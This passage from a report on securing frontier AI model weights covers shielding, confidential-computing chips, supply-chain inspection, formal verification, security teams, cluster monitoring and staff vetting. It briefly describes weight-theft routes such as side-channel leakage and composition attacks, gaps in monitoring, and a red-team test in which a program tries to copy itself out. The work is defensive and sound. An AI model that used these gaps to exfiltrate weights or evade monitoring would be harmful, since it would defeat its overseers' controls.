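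The shielding a hall needs depends on what its emissions can reveal. A developer might concentrate the shielding on the devices that hold encryption keys if an eavesdropper could recover only those keys, but every machine that processes the weights would need protection if the weights themselves could leak this way. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI study based on more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris (2025) consider it plausible that some states can steal weights directly under certain conditions. They redacted their main evidence but could share a live demonstration in which attackers worked out the architecture of a small model from the power consumption of its hardware. An architecture contains far less information than a set of weights, so the demonstration doesn't settle whether weights can be stolen this way.

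An illustrative 300-megawatt site of one million square feet might cost $9 billion for chips and servers and $3 billion for the building, including its power and cooling equipment. For a shielded SCIF in its largest size band, the 2012 model adds 140 per cent for construction and 90 per cent for security labour. At the same $487 a square foot, these additions come to about $1.12 billion.

That premium is 37 per cent of the cost of the building but only 9 per cent of the cost of the whole site, because shielded walls don't make the chips inside more expensive. Chips with their own security features are a separate purchase. Applying the 37 per cent to the chips as well would overstate the premium, at about $4.5 billion. Starting from the data centre's own building price of $3,000 a square foot would overstate it further, at $6.9 billion, mostly by adding a security premium to transformers and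 chillers.

### Why small-room prices don't scale

Even the $1.12 billion estimate is a long extrapolation. The model's largest size band starts at 50,000 square feet, a twentieth of this site's area, and some parts of the model scale to larger sites better than others.

Larger facilities need less shielding per square foot of floor. A square room of 1,000 square feet with a 12-foot ceiling has about 3.5 square feet of wall, floor and ceiling to shield for each square foot of floor. A square hall of one million square feet with a 30-foot ceiling has 2.1, about 40 per cent less. The ratio cannot fall below 2 at any size, because the floor and ceiling both need shielding. Fixed costs per square foot fall faster. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a contractor, notes that items such as a soundproof door or an alarm system cost the same in a tiny SCIF as in a huge one.

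The model's estimate for security labour scales badly. Its 90 per cent comes to $438 million, enough to employ almost 1,100 people for two years at $200,000 a year each, which looks like far too many to watch one building site.

Power and cooling, by contrast, raise the cost. The Department of Defense warns that equipment rooms in SCIFs can produce up to five times as much heat per square foot as a typical office, which is too much for ordinary air conditioning. The hall in the example would have to remove about 300 watts per square foot. Its cooling pipes and power feeds must pass through the shielded shell without letting signals leak out, and prices for small rooms don't include filters or openings for hundreds of megawatts.

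Floor area is also a poor measure of how much computing a hall contains. If engineers packed the same chips into half the space, the estimated premium would fall to $560 million, but the site would use as much power and need as many shielded racks. A planner should therefore price the shell by area, the racks by number, and the filters and openings from an engineering design. At 120 kilowatts per rack, for example, the site would have 2,500 racks, and every $10,000 of shielding per rack would add $25 million.

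None of this protects the equipment outside the shell. Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who identified an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. Simple add-ons could block the cheapest versions of this attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A budget based on the draft SL5 standard should include protection against such attacks, because the draft also aims to keep systems available.

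The American Security Project wants at least $2 billion of extra spending on cyber and physical defences for American AI data centres by 2030. The single hall in the example would take more than half of that, which suggests that the proposal is for protection far below SL5.

### Retrofit or new construction

IAPS concluded that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. Its summary doesn't estimate the saving, but the illustrative hall suggests that much of it comes from not having to shut down hardware already in use. If the $9 billion of chips and servers has a useful life of five years, each idle month wastes $150 million. An eight-month shutdown to shield the floor, walls and ceiling would waste $1.2 billion, more than the estimated premium for building the hall securely. A developer could reduce the loss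 by moving the machines elsewhere or working on one section at a time, if the hall's design allowed it.

An AI security expert who often works with leading developers told Harris and Harris that moving from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new data centres, and several other specialists agreed. Many defences against emissions, such as a minimum distance between air-conditioning ducts and sensitive equipment, depend on the building's layout. Harris and Harris conclude that existing sites cannot meet suitable TEMPEST standards. They base this judgement on interviews and don't describe a failed retrofit that would prove it.

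A new building also allows a different kind of data centre. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, started from a generic design and removed every step and feature that the site could do without. The result is a special-purpose facility with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, which has to tolerate delays and interruptions. They write that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". Researchers who change their code every day could hardly use a site with fixed software.

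The case for new construction is weaker for offices than for data halls. Strategic Solutions Unlimited says fitting out an existing building is typically the cheapest way to create a SCIF. Adding radio shielding to a finished SCIF is expensive, according to Bisnow, but owners are considering it. Moving staff out of an office during the work is also easier than moving machines out of a data hall. A developer could therefore convert a suitable office and build a new data hall.

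Building a new hall takes longer. Harris and Harris report that construction can take well over a year and that many critical components are back-ordered for several years. The expert they quote on SL5 also thought SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". Even 18 months is three times the roughly six months that Dean's more favourable scenario implies.

A developer can test parts of a design cheaply before committing to it at full size. Harris and Harris suggest starting with a single chip, or a group of eight with a simulated network, and letting specialists attack it. Faults found at this stage cost little to fix, but fixing them in a finished hall might mean opening up its walls.

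## Obtaining secure chips, encryption hardware and a trusted supply chain

A shielded hall keeps outsiders away from the machines but does little against an attacker who already controls a server inside or who altered a chip before delivery. The draft SL5 standard therefore sets requirements for the hardware itself, and in March 2026 commercial AI chips did not meet all of them.

### What SL5 asks of an AI chip

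Frontier models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel, such as NVIDIA's GPUs. A server with an ordinary processor, called the host, sends them data and commands. Normally, anyone who controls the host can also read the accelerator's memory, including the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the cables or physically attacks the chip. The accelerator would receive encrypted weights, decrypt them internally and encrypt anything confidential before the host could see it.

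This requires five features. The right-hand column shows how fully Blackwell, NVIDIA's 2024 GPU generation, provides them, according to the draft standard and the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

| Feature that SL5 requires | What Blackwell provides |
|---|---|
| Root of trust: a protected unit with its own keys, which lets the chip prove its identity and show what firmware it runs | Yes. NVIDIA fuses a key into each chip, and the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed |
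| Memory that the host cannot read, with the chip itself controlling access | Partly. The protection depends on security features in the host's Intel or AMD processor |
| Encrypted links between chips | Yes, among up to eight GPUs |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted during use | No. The design counters simple taps on the wiring but excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
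| Execution of signed code only, including the programs that make up each job | Partly. Checking of code beyond the firmware depends on the host's processor |

Signatures alone do not solve the last problem, because an attacker can misuse approved code. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of memory and another might send results to the host. Each is harmless in normal use, but an attacker who runs them in the right order could send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

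NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack of its next-generation Vera Rubin hardware in which 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the links between them form one security domain, compared with eight GPUs for Blackwell. This narrows one gap further, but the host processors are still inside that domain, so Rubin does not appear to give the accelerator the independence from its host that SL5 requires. NVIDIA also does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks in that description.

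Buyers of other accelerators have less information to rely on. Thiergart and colleagues describe the gaps in only one commercial chip, Blackwell. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component, while AMD's Helios rack prioritizes open standards. A developer that uses Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips would have to ask the maker the same five questions and test the answers.

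NVIDIA's customers can check only part of what they buy, which is a weak basis for trusting a chip against an attacker with a billion-dollar budget. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered and incomplete documents. Only the driver module had public source code, and the paper could offer only informed speculation about some components.

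### Why a late buyer waits a generation

A chipmaker must settle a chip's security features before tape-out, when it sends the finished design for manufacture. New firmware can later change how the chip uses its circuits, but it cannot add an encryption engine that the chip lacks. The process starts with the developer's security requirements. Under the draft standard, developers would write these into purchase contracts while the chip is still at the architecture stage. The architects then make decisions such as which circuits will protect the memory and where the keys will be stored, and engineers produce and test a detailed design. After tape-out, the factory makes the chips, and the chipmaker finishes the firmware and drivers that switch the security features on. Finally, the developer tests a sample of the chips and installs the rest.

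The encrypted links show how long this can take. NVIDIA announced Hopper, its first GPU generation with confidential computing, in March 2022, and the white paper's general release followed in February 2024. Traffic between Hopper GPUs was still unencrypted. Blackwell, announced in March 2024, had the hardware to encrypt it, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) listed confidential computing on the B200, a Blackwell GPU, for only one GPU at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) had measured it on eight by June 2026. A customer who noticed that this encryption was missing when NVIDIA announced Hopper would therefore have waited at least 41 months for it.

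NVIDIA says Vera Rubin is already going into full production, so a new customer can no longer influence its circuits. If NVIDIA keeps to about two years between generations, the next will arrive around 2028. A feature that misses that design will arrive around 2030, too late for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028/2029. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

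Some developers could write the requirement themselves. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), notes that model developers increasingly design their own chips. A developer that does so doesn't have to persuade a supplier, but it still has to take the chip through architecture, tape-out and production.

Tamper protection may take longest, because the government holds part of the relevant knowledge. Nevo notes that the United States has declined to share some anti-tamper technology and proposes that it license or release more. He also wants public money to bring new hardware defences to at least Technology Readiness Level 5, where engineers have tested the main components in realistic conditions. A chip maker would still have to turn the result into a product.

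### Restricting what existing chips may run

The draft standard describes a way for developers to work around one of the missing features without the chip maker's help. A kernel is a small program that runs on an accelerator, for example to multiply two tables of numbers. A fused kernel performs several such steps as a single program, so the host cannot interrupt or rearrange them. A developer could allow only fused kernels in the weight enclave, after verifying that none of them can leak the weights, alone or in combination.

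Fusing kernels makes the checking more manageable. An attacker can choose among 10,000 ordered pairs and a million sequences of three with 100 separate kernels, but only 25 pairs and 125 sequences of three with five fused ones. Real attacks could use longer sequences and different inputs, so verifiers would need general arguments about what the code can do as well as tests of individual cases.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that this approach may make systems more complex to build, but they do not estimate the cost. As an illustration, 30 specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $30 million over two years. Further costs would follow whenever researchers changed how the model computes, because the team would have to verify the code again. The draft also leaves open whether the method can work at all for training, fine-tuning or research into a model's internal workings.

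Verified kernels also do not fix the chip's other weaknesses, so someone could still open the chip and read its memory. Another defence against composition attacks would be a firmware check on the order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. With Ascend-CC, the user also does not have to trust the host processor. But this approach needs suitable firmware in the accelerator, which requires the maker's cooperation.

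Even ordinary confidential computing requires engineers to adapt their code. NVIDIA says that some functions of CUDA, its programming system, do not work in the protected mode. The mode also disables the counters that engineers use to find slow code, because an attacker could learn from them too. NVIDIA provides a separate development setting where the counters work.

### How much computing power the protection uses

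Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs. The protected calculations ran at almost full speed, and the delays came from communication. Each command from the host took about 12 microseconds longer, and encryption cut the bandwidth between GPUs by roughly 10 to 18 per cent.

Software largely determines how much the slower commands matter. On standard serving software, the small model Qwen3-8B produced 34 to 39 per cent less output on a single GPU, because the GPU stood idle while it waited for data to reach the host. Patches that moved this copying into the background cut the loss for a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to a median of 1.2 per cent and a maximum of 6.5 per cent across ten combinations of prompt and answer length.

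Bundling commands also reduces the slowdown. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the engineers recorded all the commands as one unit. Fused kernels also reduce the number of commands, so a developer that adopted them for security might recover some speed.

The loss also depends on the length of the answer. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3 per cent on eight GPUs when it wrote answers of 2,048 tokens, but 14 per cent when it wrote 256. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more output.

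NVIDIA's own results are similar. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, from July 2026, advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance. On the newer B300, NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length.

Older hardware lost more throughput. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one Hopper GPU and reported that throughput was 17.7 and 21.1 per cent higher without protection than with it. Restoring the original output would therefore take that much extra hardware. The losses were 15.0 and 17.5 per cent of normal output. The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous users, which a test under light load would miss.

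Protection slows training more than serving because GPUs must constantly exchange results during training. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, trained 3.03 times more slowly on four protected GPUs even after software tuning. Asad and Grunseid measured a far smaller slowdown on Blackwell GPUs.

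| Study | Hardware | Job | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | Four GPUs | Training GPT-2-XL | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | One H100 | Serving Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | One H100 | Serving Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | One B200 | Serving Qwen3-8B, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Eight B200s | Serving MiniMax-M2.7, patched software, long answers | About 3% |
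| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 12% |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | B300 server | Serving Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

None of these tests covers a frontier training run, which spreads one job over thousands of servers. Normally a GPU can pass data straight to the network card, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks that route on the system Asad and Grunseid used, so the data must travel through the host processors at both ends. They measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the protected path between a GPU and its host, while a 400-gigabit network card can carry 50. The 12 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of training across servers. A newer industry protocol, TDISP, could restore the direct route once processors, GPUs and network cards all support it.

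### The price of lost computing

The illustrative 300-megawatt site from the previous section contains $9 billion of chips and servers with a useful life of five years. Suppose the owner uses all of it for training, and protection slows it as much as it slowed the 41-billion-parameter model, whose training steps took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without. The cluster would do 88.3 per cent of its normal work. The lost 11.7 per cent would represent about $1.05 billion of the hardware's cost over five years, or $210 million a year.

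That is close to the estimated $1.12 billion premium for the secure building. Buying enough hardware to recover the lost output would cost slightly more, about $1.19 billion, not including the extra space and electricity.

If the same cluster only served customers, a 3 per cent loss would cost $270 million, while a 39 per cent loss from unpatched software would cost $3.5 billion, far more than a team of good performance engineers. Each percentage point of loss costs $90 million, so a planner should measure the loss during training across several servers before ordering a cluster.

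### Encryptors for links between sites

An SL5 network may connect a data centre with a distant office if both meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors in series on each connection, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Each encryptor needs a partner at the far end, so one link takes at least four devices, and a backup link would double that.

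The slower product limits the link's speed, and the link stops if either product fails. If each layer worked 99.9 per cent of the time, for example, the link would work about 99.8 per cent of the time and be down for some 17 hours a year, instead of about nine with a single layer. The draft does not specify how to provide backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

Each device must be validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. A laboratory tests the product, and a government programme reviews the results before issuing a certificate. A developer can avoid the wait for certification by buying a product that already has a certificate, provided it covers the product's exact hardware and firmware. Government agencies and their contractors can also buy encryptors that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard,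 known as Type 1. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether Level 3 is enough against the most capable states.

The draft does not require post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to withstand quantum computers), but buyers should also ask about it. A state can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later if a quantum computer breaks the method the devices used to agree on their keys. Replacing that method later may require a new round of validation, so a developer could save time by choosing products that already have certified post-quantum methods.

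The draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand a top state attacker, even with several validated encryptors in series. It also requires hardened, alarmed conduits for all weight-enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, including encrypted traffic.

### Inspecting chips and suppliers

Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured". Heavy demand has shortened development cycles. Attackers can tamper with accelerators, servers or network equipment before they arrive. One attractive target is the small management processor on each server's main board, which lets technicians control the machine remotely. It runs independently of the operating system, so malicious code there can survive completely reinstalling the operating system.

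The draft standard calls for developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security terms down to subcontractors and investigate suppliers four or five steps up the supply chain. Developers must also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip gives valid proof of its identity and rejects unsigned firmware.

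Inspecting a small sample of chips is enough to find a fault that they all share, but much less likely to find tampering with only a few. The illustrative site has 2,500 racks of 72 GPUs, or 180,000 in total. If an attacker had altered ten of these GPUs, a random inspection of 1 per cent would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including any of the ten. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors would have to examine about 26 per cent, or some 47,000 GPUs.

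The draft recommends inspecting chips with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. At an assumed $1,000 per chip, 47,000 inspections would cost $47 million. That is small compared with the price of the cluster, but at 200 chips a day the inspections would take almost eight months. To avoid delaying the cluster, a developer would need to inspect chips as they arrived or pay for several inspection lines. Inspectors could also miss a well-hidden change, so the draft also recommends that chip makers guard against tampering during design and manufacture.

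Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one of them is compromised, and Thiergart and colleagues recommend it where the market allows. This is expensive for accelerators because a developer would have to adapt and verify its software for each type of chip. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip manufacturers, could help with some components, but private companies can use it only for government contracts. Nevo wants the government to go further by tracking components from factory to data centre, listing trusted suppliers and perhaps keeping a strategic reserve of critical parts. A reserve would let a developer replace suspect hardware without waiting behind other buyers.

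## Hardening the software and staffing the security organisation

A secure chip still runs whatever software its owner approves, so one flaw in that software can expose the weights. Engineers therefore cut the amount of code that can reach the weights, audit or rewrite what remains, and prove mathematically that the most important parts work correctly. Once the system is running, staff watch it for signs of attack and expert testers keep trying to break in.

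### Cutting and auditing the code

Cutting code comes first because every remaining line costs money to check. Even widely used security software has flaws. RAND counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic.

Under the SL4 benchmark, machines with sensitive access may run only programs on an approved list, and new programs normally need a thorough security review. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. RAND expected securing them, or building an in-house alternative, to take a "very significant effort". Guo and Tomlinson describe an attack through such dependencies in December 2022, when someone planted a malicious package among those of PyTorch, a standard framework for training models.

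Auditing is affordable even for a large body of code. Suppose an auditor checks 100 lines an hour, works 1,500 hours a year and costs $500,000 a year. Ten million lines would take 67 person-years and cost $33 million, while 100,000 lines would take eight months and cost about $330,000. These illustrative figures assume that one person reads each line once. Auditors miss flaws, and they would have to reread the code as it changed.

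### What mathematical proof costs

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. The best-documented example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls which other programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) puts the total effort at 22.7 person-years, or $362 per line of code. Design and coding took only 2.2 of those person-years. Another nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, so the team estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years, or $127 per line.

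High-grade conventional certification costs about $1,000 per line of code by an industry rule of thumb. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, calculates that certifying its kernel this way would have cost $8.7 million and given less assurance than formal verification. Good low-level code is expensive even without formal verification. According to microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), seL4 cost only two to three times as much as a comparable unverified kernel.

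Formal verification found 144 defects in the kernel's code, in addition to 16 found earlier through student projects and early work on another version of the kernel. Many were simple mistakes, such as typos, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The headline figure excludes some of the work a developer guarding weights would need. A kernel that meets its specification can still leak secrets if the specification allows it, and proving that seL4 keeps information confidential took another 3.4 person-years. Later changes also need new proofs. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and one redesign of the scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, took nine person-months of proof work. Code that researchers rewrite every week is therefore a poor candidate for verification.

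Wages have changed the price too. The seL4 figures imply about $139,000 per person-year, far less than a frontier developer would pay. This illustrative table applies the kernel's labour per line to specialists who cost $500,000 a year:

| Code to verify | At the team's estimate for a repeat project | At the labour seL4 actually took |
|---|---|---|
| 8,700 lines, about the size of seL4 | $4 million | $11 million |
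| 100,000 lines | $46 million | $130 million |
| 10 million lines | $4.6 billion | $13 billion |

The larger estimates are probably too low, because the parts of a large program interact in more ways and its programmers seldom designed it to be proved correct. A developer could afford to verify a compact program that controls access to the weights, but not a general-purpose operating system and training platform.

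An AI developer could instead use a small verified kernel to keep unverified programs apart. Klein and colleagues describe a device on which the seL4 kernel starts two components that share no memory, each running a complete copy of Linux. An attacker who took over one copy would still have to get past the kernel to reach the other. This protects programs on ordinary processors, so the code on the accelerators would need its own checks.

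RAND's benchmarks require formal verification only at SL5, and only for the hardware components most critical to the weights' security. They don't require it for software.

### The security team and its testers

RAND specifies skills as well as numbers. The requirements build up from one level to the next:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with hands-on experience of state-level hacking | At least one | At least ten, with experience of both attack and defence | No separate figure |
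| Finding unknown flaws | Continuous testing by the security team | A significant number of experts who can find new zero-days of global importance | A dedicated team that searches for zero-days relevant to the system |
| Outside testers | An elite, well-funded team with access to code, designs and employee credentials | A team with a proven record against capable foreign intelligence services | No separate requirement |

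The developer has to look for zero-days itself because states keep theirs secret. RAND compares the SL5 team to Google's Project Zero, a group that searches for flaws in widely used software.

Testing at SL4 includes attempts to steal the developer's weights. A program inside the protected system continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet, while human testers start at the server that holds the weights and look for a way to get them out. Other testers try to break into the building.

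At $500,000 a person, the SL4 team of about 100 would cost $50 million a year. If five outside testers spent six months a year on each independent layer of defence, testing at the same rate would add $5 million a year for the four layers at SL4, or $10 million for the eight at SL5. These sums are small for a frontier developer, but the team could cost much more than its salaries if it had the authority RAND wants it to have, which is to veto product and network decisions, even commercially important ones.

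### What Microsoft and the banks spend

The largest public comparison is Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to fix weaknesses in its own systems. The April edition of *Securing our future* (Microsoft, 2025) reports the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 person-years, or $7.8 billion at an assumed $250,000 each. The November edition raises the number of engineers to 35,000.

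A model developer has far less to clean up than Microsoft, which by July 2026 had shut down 1.4 million unused applications and removed public access from more than 732,000 resources, such as stored data and servers. Microsoft's total is therefore a poor guide to a developer's costs, but it suggests that most of the work falls on the engineers who build and run the systems rather than on the security team. For example, if a developer's 2,000 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on security, that would take 200 person-years of work each year. At $500,000 per person-year, this would cost $100 million a year, twice the payroll of the SL4 team.

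Large banks have faced determined attackers for longer. Bank of America's chief executive said in 2021 that the bank was spending more than $1 billion a year on cybersecurity, up from $300–400 million when he took over in 2010, according to Retail Banker International's *Bank of America ramps up cybersecurity spending to $1bn a year*. An earlier survey reported by Insurance Journal (2019) found that big financial firms spent up to $3,000 per employee, which would have meant about $750 million a year at JPMorgan Chase.

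The billion-dollar figure shows that a company can sustain security spending on this scale, but the banks' spending per employee is a poor guide for AI developers. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would spend only $15 million, less than a third of the SL4 team's payroll. Banks spread their spending over hundreds of thousands of employees and protect customer accounts and payments, whereas a developer has a small staff and must protect a few files that a state may badly want. The bank figures also predate the recent surge in AI-assisted attacks.

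### How AI changes the cost

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. The July edition of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, account permissions, network layout and running state together to find combinations of weaknesses that a review of any one part would miss. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90 per cent of the agents' findings, so they waste little time on false reports. That percentage does not measure how many flaws the agents missed.

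Repairs have not sped up as much as the discovery of vulnerabilities. JPMorganChase's *200 days into the frontier* (2026), written by the bank's technology leaders, warns that discovery and the automation of attacks are moving "at warp speed" while remediation is not. Repairs are easy to automate when someone else has already written the patch. Microsoft's automated systems fix about 3 million such vulnerabilities a month in its containers, which are packages of software that run as a unit. A new flaw in a developer's own code takes longer to repair because engineers must confirm it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. If AI found 300 such flaws a month and engineers could repair 100, they would have 2,400 unrepaired flaws after a year, and the list of them would be valuable to attackers.

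From SL3 upwards, the RAND benchmarks require critical security updates to be installed on production systems within seven days. At an SL5 site, staff would also have to carry each update across the air gap, so many newly found flaws would mean constant work even if every patch were free.

Banks are already complaining about the cost of defending against AI threats. *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, compared paying AI companies for this protection to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". An executive at another large American bank expects system upgrades to cost more than AI saves through higher productivity, according to the Chinese news report *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026). The same report cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that overhauling banks' systems worldwide would cost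 about $12 billion on the original schedule but up to $25 billion if rushed. These figures are second-hand and mainly concern replacing encryption, but they suggest that rushing can double the cost of security engineering.

A frontier developer is better placed than a bank because it can run its own models on its own code at cost. It also has more to gain from AI-written proofs. Models can now write long proofs that a computer checks step by step, and a valid proof is equally good whether a person or a model wrote it. In the estimate for repeating seL4, proof work accounts for about 6 of the 8 person-years. If models did 90 per cent of that work, the total would fall to 2.6 person-years, and the cost would fall from $4 million to $1.3 million at the wages assumed above.

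People would still have to decide what to prove. seL4's security proofs revealed ways information could leak that surprised even engineers who had worked on the kernel for years, and the team dealt with most of them by adding conditions on how users must configure the kernel. A model could produce a flawless proof of a statement that omits such a condition. Counting lines of proof won't reveal the omission, and microkerneldude's *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) questions even the common use of those counts to measure effort. A buyer should ask how many hours experts spent and exactly what the theorem covers.

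Attackers have the same tools. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI lets less skilled people mount attacks, speeds up the development of zero-days and makes attacks more cost-effective. An operation with RAND's SL4 budget of $10 million may therefore achieve some of what once took a much larger one, and a defence designed against the attackers of 2024 may no longer meet the level it was rated for. AI should also reduce the cost of checking each line of code, but planners shouldn't cut the security budget, because the savings will probably have to pay for repairs and stronger defences. A developer with a small, stable codebase benefits most, since its engineers have a realistic chance of fixing the flaws that AI finds.

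### Watching a cluster and stopping it

Ordinary security monitoring inspects traffic as it enters a network or passes between its parts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that monitoring methods that work in corporate networks may be infeasible at the speeds found in data centres that train frontier models. An enormous volume of data flows between the chips in these centres, and the networks connecting the chips have no points where a security device could inspect it.

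The illustrative 300-megawatt site has 180,000 GPUs. If each sent 50 gigabytes a second, the capacity of a 400-gigabit network card, the total would be 9 petabytes a second. Storing one day of that traffic at $10 a terabyte would cost $7.8 billion, almost as much as the site's chips and servers. Storing 100-byte summaries of each gigabyte instead would take 78 terabytes and cost less than $1,000 for the same day. Summaries can show that a machine is receiving data it shouldn't, but not what the data contains.

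The site's exits are much easier to watch. At the SL4 limit of about 3 kilobytes a second for a two-terabyte model, software can inspect every byte. An operator could inspect all traffic at the exits and summaries of the traffic inside. This would help catch theft, but an intruder could sabotage a training run without sending anything out.

RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for an alert whenever a communication falls outside a small set of well-understood behaviours. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, so staff must distinguish attacks from ordinary faults. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one in a million events would give analysts ten false alarms to investigate every day if it checked 10 million events a day.

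Investigating while the cluster runs takes only the analysts' time, but stopping the cluster is expensive. Over a five-year life, the site's $9 billion of chips and servers lose about $205,000 of their value every hour, which is wasted when they sit idle. One six-hour stop a week would waste $64 million a year, more than the SL4 team's payroll. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that this lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. Managers will be tempted to let a suspicious run continue, which gives a real intruder more time.

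Disconnecting a single rack wastes only about $82 an hour if the rest of the cluster can keep running. Guo and Tomlinson describe a recovery method in which the remaining machines redo only the lost part of a training step. But isolating one rack does little good if the attacker controls the management systems, because a compromise there can spread across the whole cluster. A developer should therefore decide in advance which alarms justify a full stop and who can order one. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends written response plans for incidents such as weight theft.

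Pausing a run safely also depends on checkpoints, the saved copies of the model from which training can resume. These copies are portable, so the storage that holds them needs the same protection as the cluster.

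## Vetting staff and keeping talent

A developer can vet the staff who need access to a model's stored checkpoints either by seeking government security clearances for them or by investigating them itself. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, and foreign citizens can't normally get one. A developer can investigate anyone it employs, but its investigators can't search the intelligence files that might expose a spy.

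### How a government clearance works

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides vetting into six steps. First, the employer makes a conditional job offer and arranges sponsorship. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire and, for many jobs, gives fingerprints. Next, the sponsoring agency runs quick database checks and may grant an interim clearance. An investigator then checks records and, where the job requires it, interviews the candidate and people who know them. An adjudicator reviews the file and decides whether the candidate is eligible, and some agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological examination. Finally, the successful candidate enters continuous vetting, an automated system that keeps checking databases for arrests, debts, foreign travel and other signs of risk.

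A candidate for a security clearance needs a job that requires access to classified information and a sponsor, which can be a government agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance. A developer's own weights are not classified, so guarding them does not qualify an employee for one. A developer with a defence contract could get clearances for the people who work on that contract, but probably not for its whole research department.

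The company needs a clearance too, which includes a review of its foreign owners and investors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles these reviews and also conducts more than 95 per cent of federal background investigations. DCSA aims to vet 90 per cent of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork.

Citizenship is the strictest limit on who can get a security clearance. An executive order restricts clearances to US citizens, although agencies with compelling reasons can grant limited access to foreigners who have special expertise.

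### Processing times and prices

The latest vetting times for contractors' staff are from a ClearanceJobs report on a meeting between DCSA and industry. DCSA (2025) set the prices for the year that began in October 2026.

| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |
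| Price of the investigation | $455 | $5,890 |
| Price with adjudication, for the defence department | $735 | $6,240 |

DCSA bills government agencies, not the companies whose staff it investigates. Even if a developer had to pay the fee, the wait would cost it far more. A researcher who costs $500,000 a year and sits idle for 243 days costs the company $333,000, more than 50 times the fee for a Top Secret investigation.

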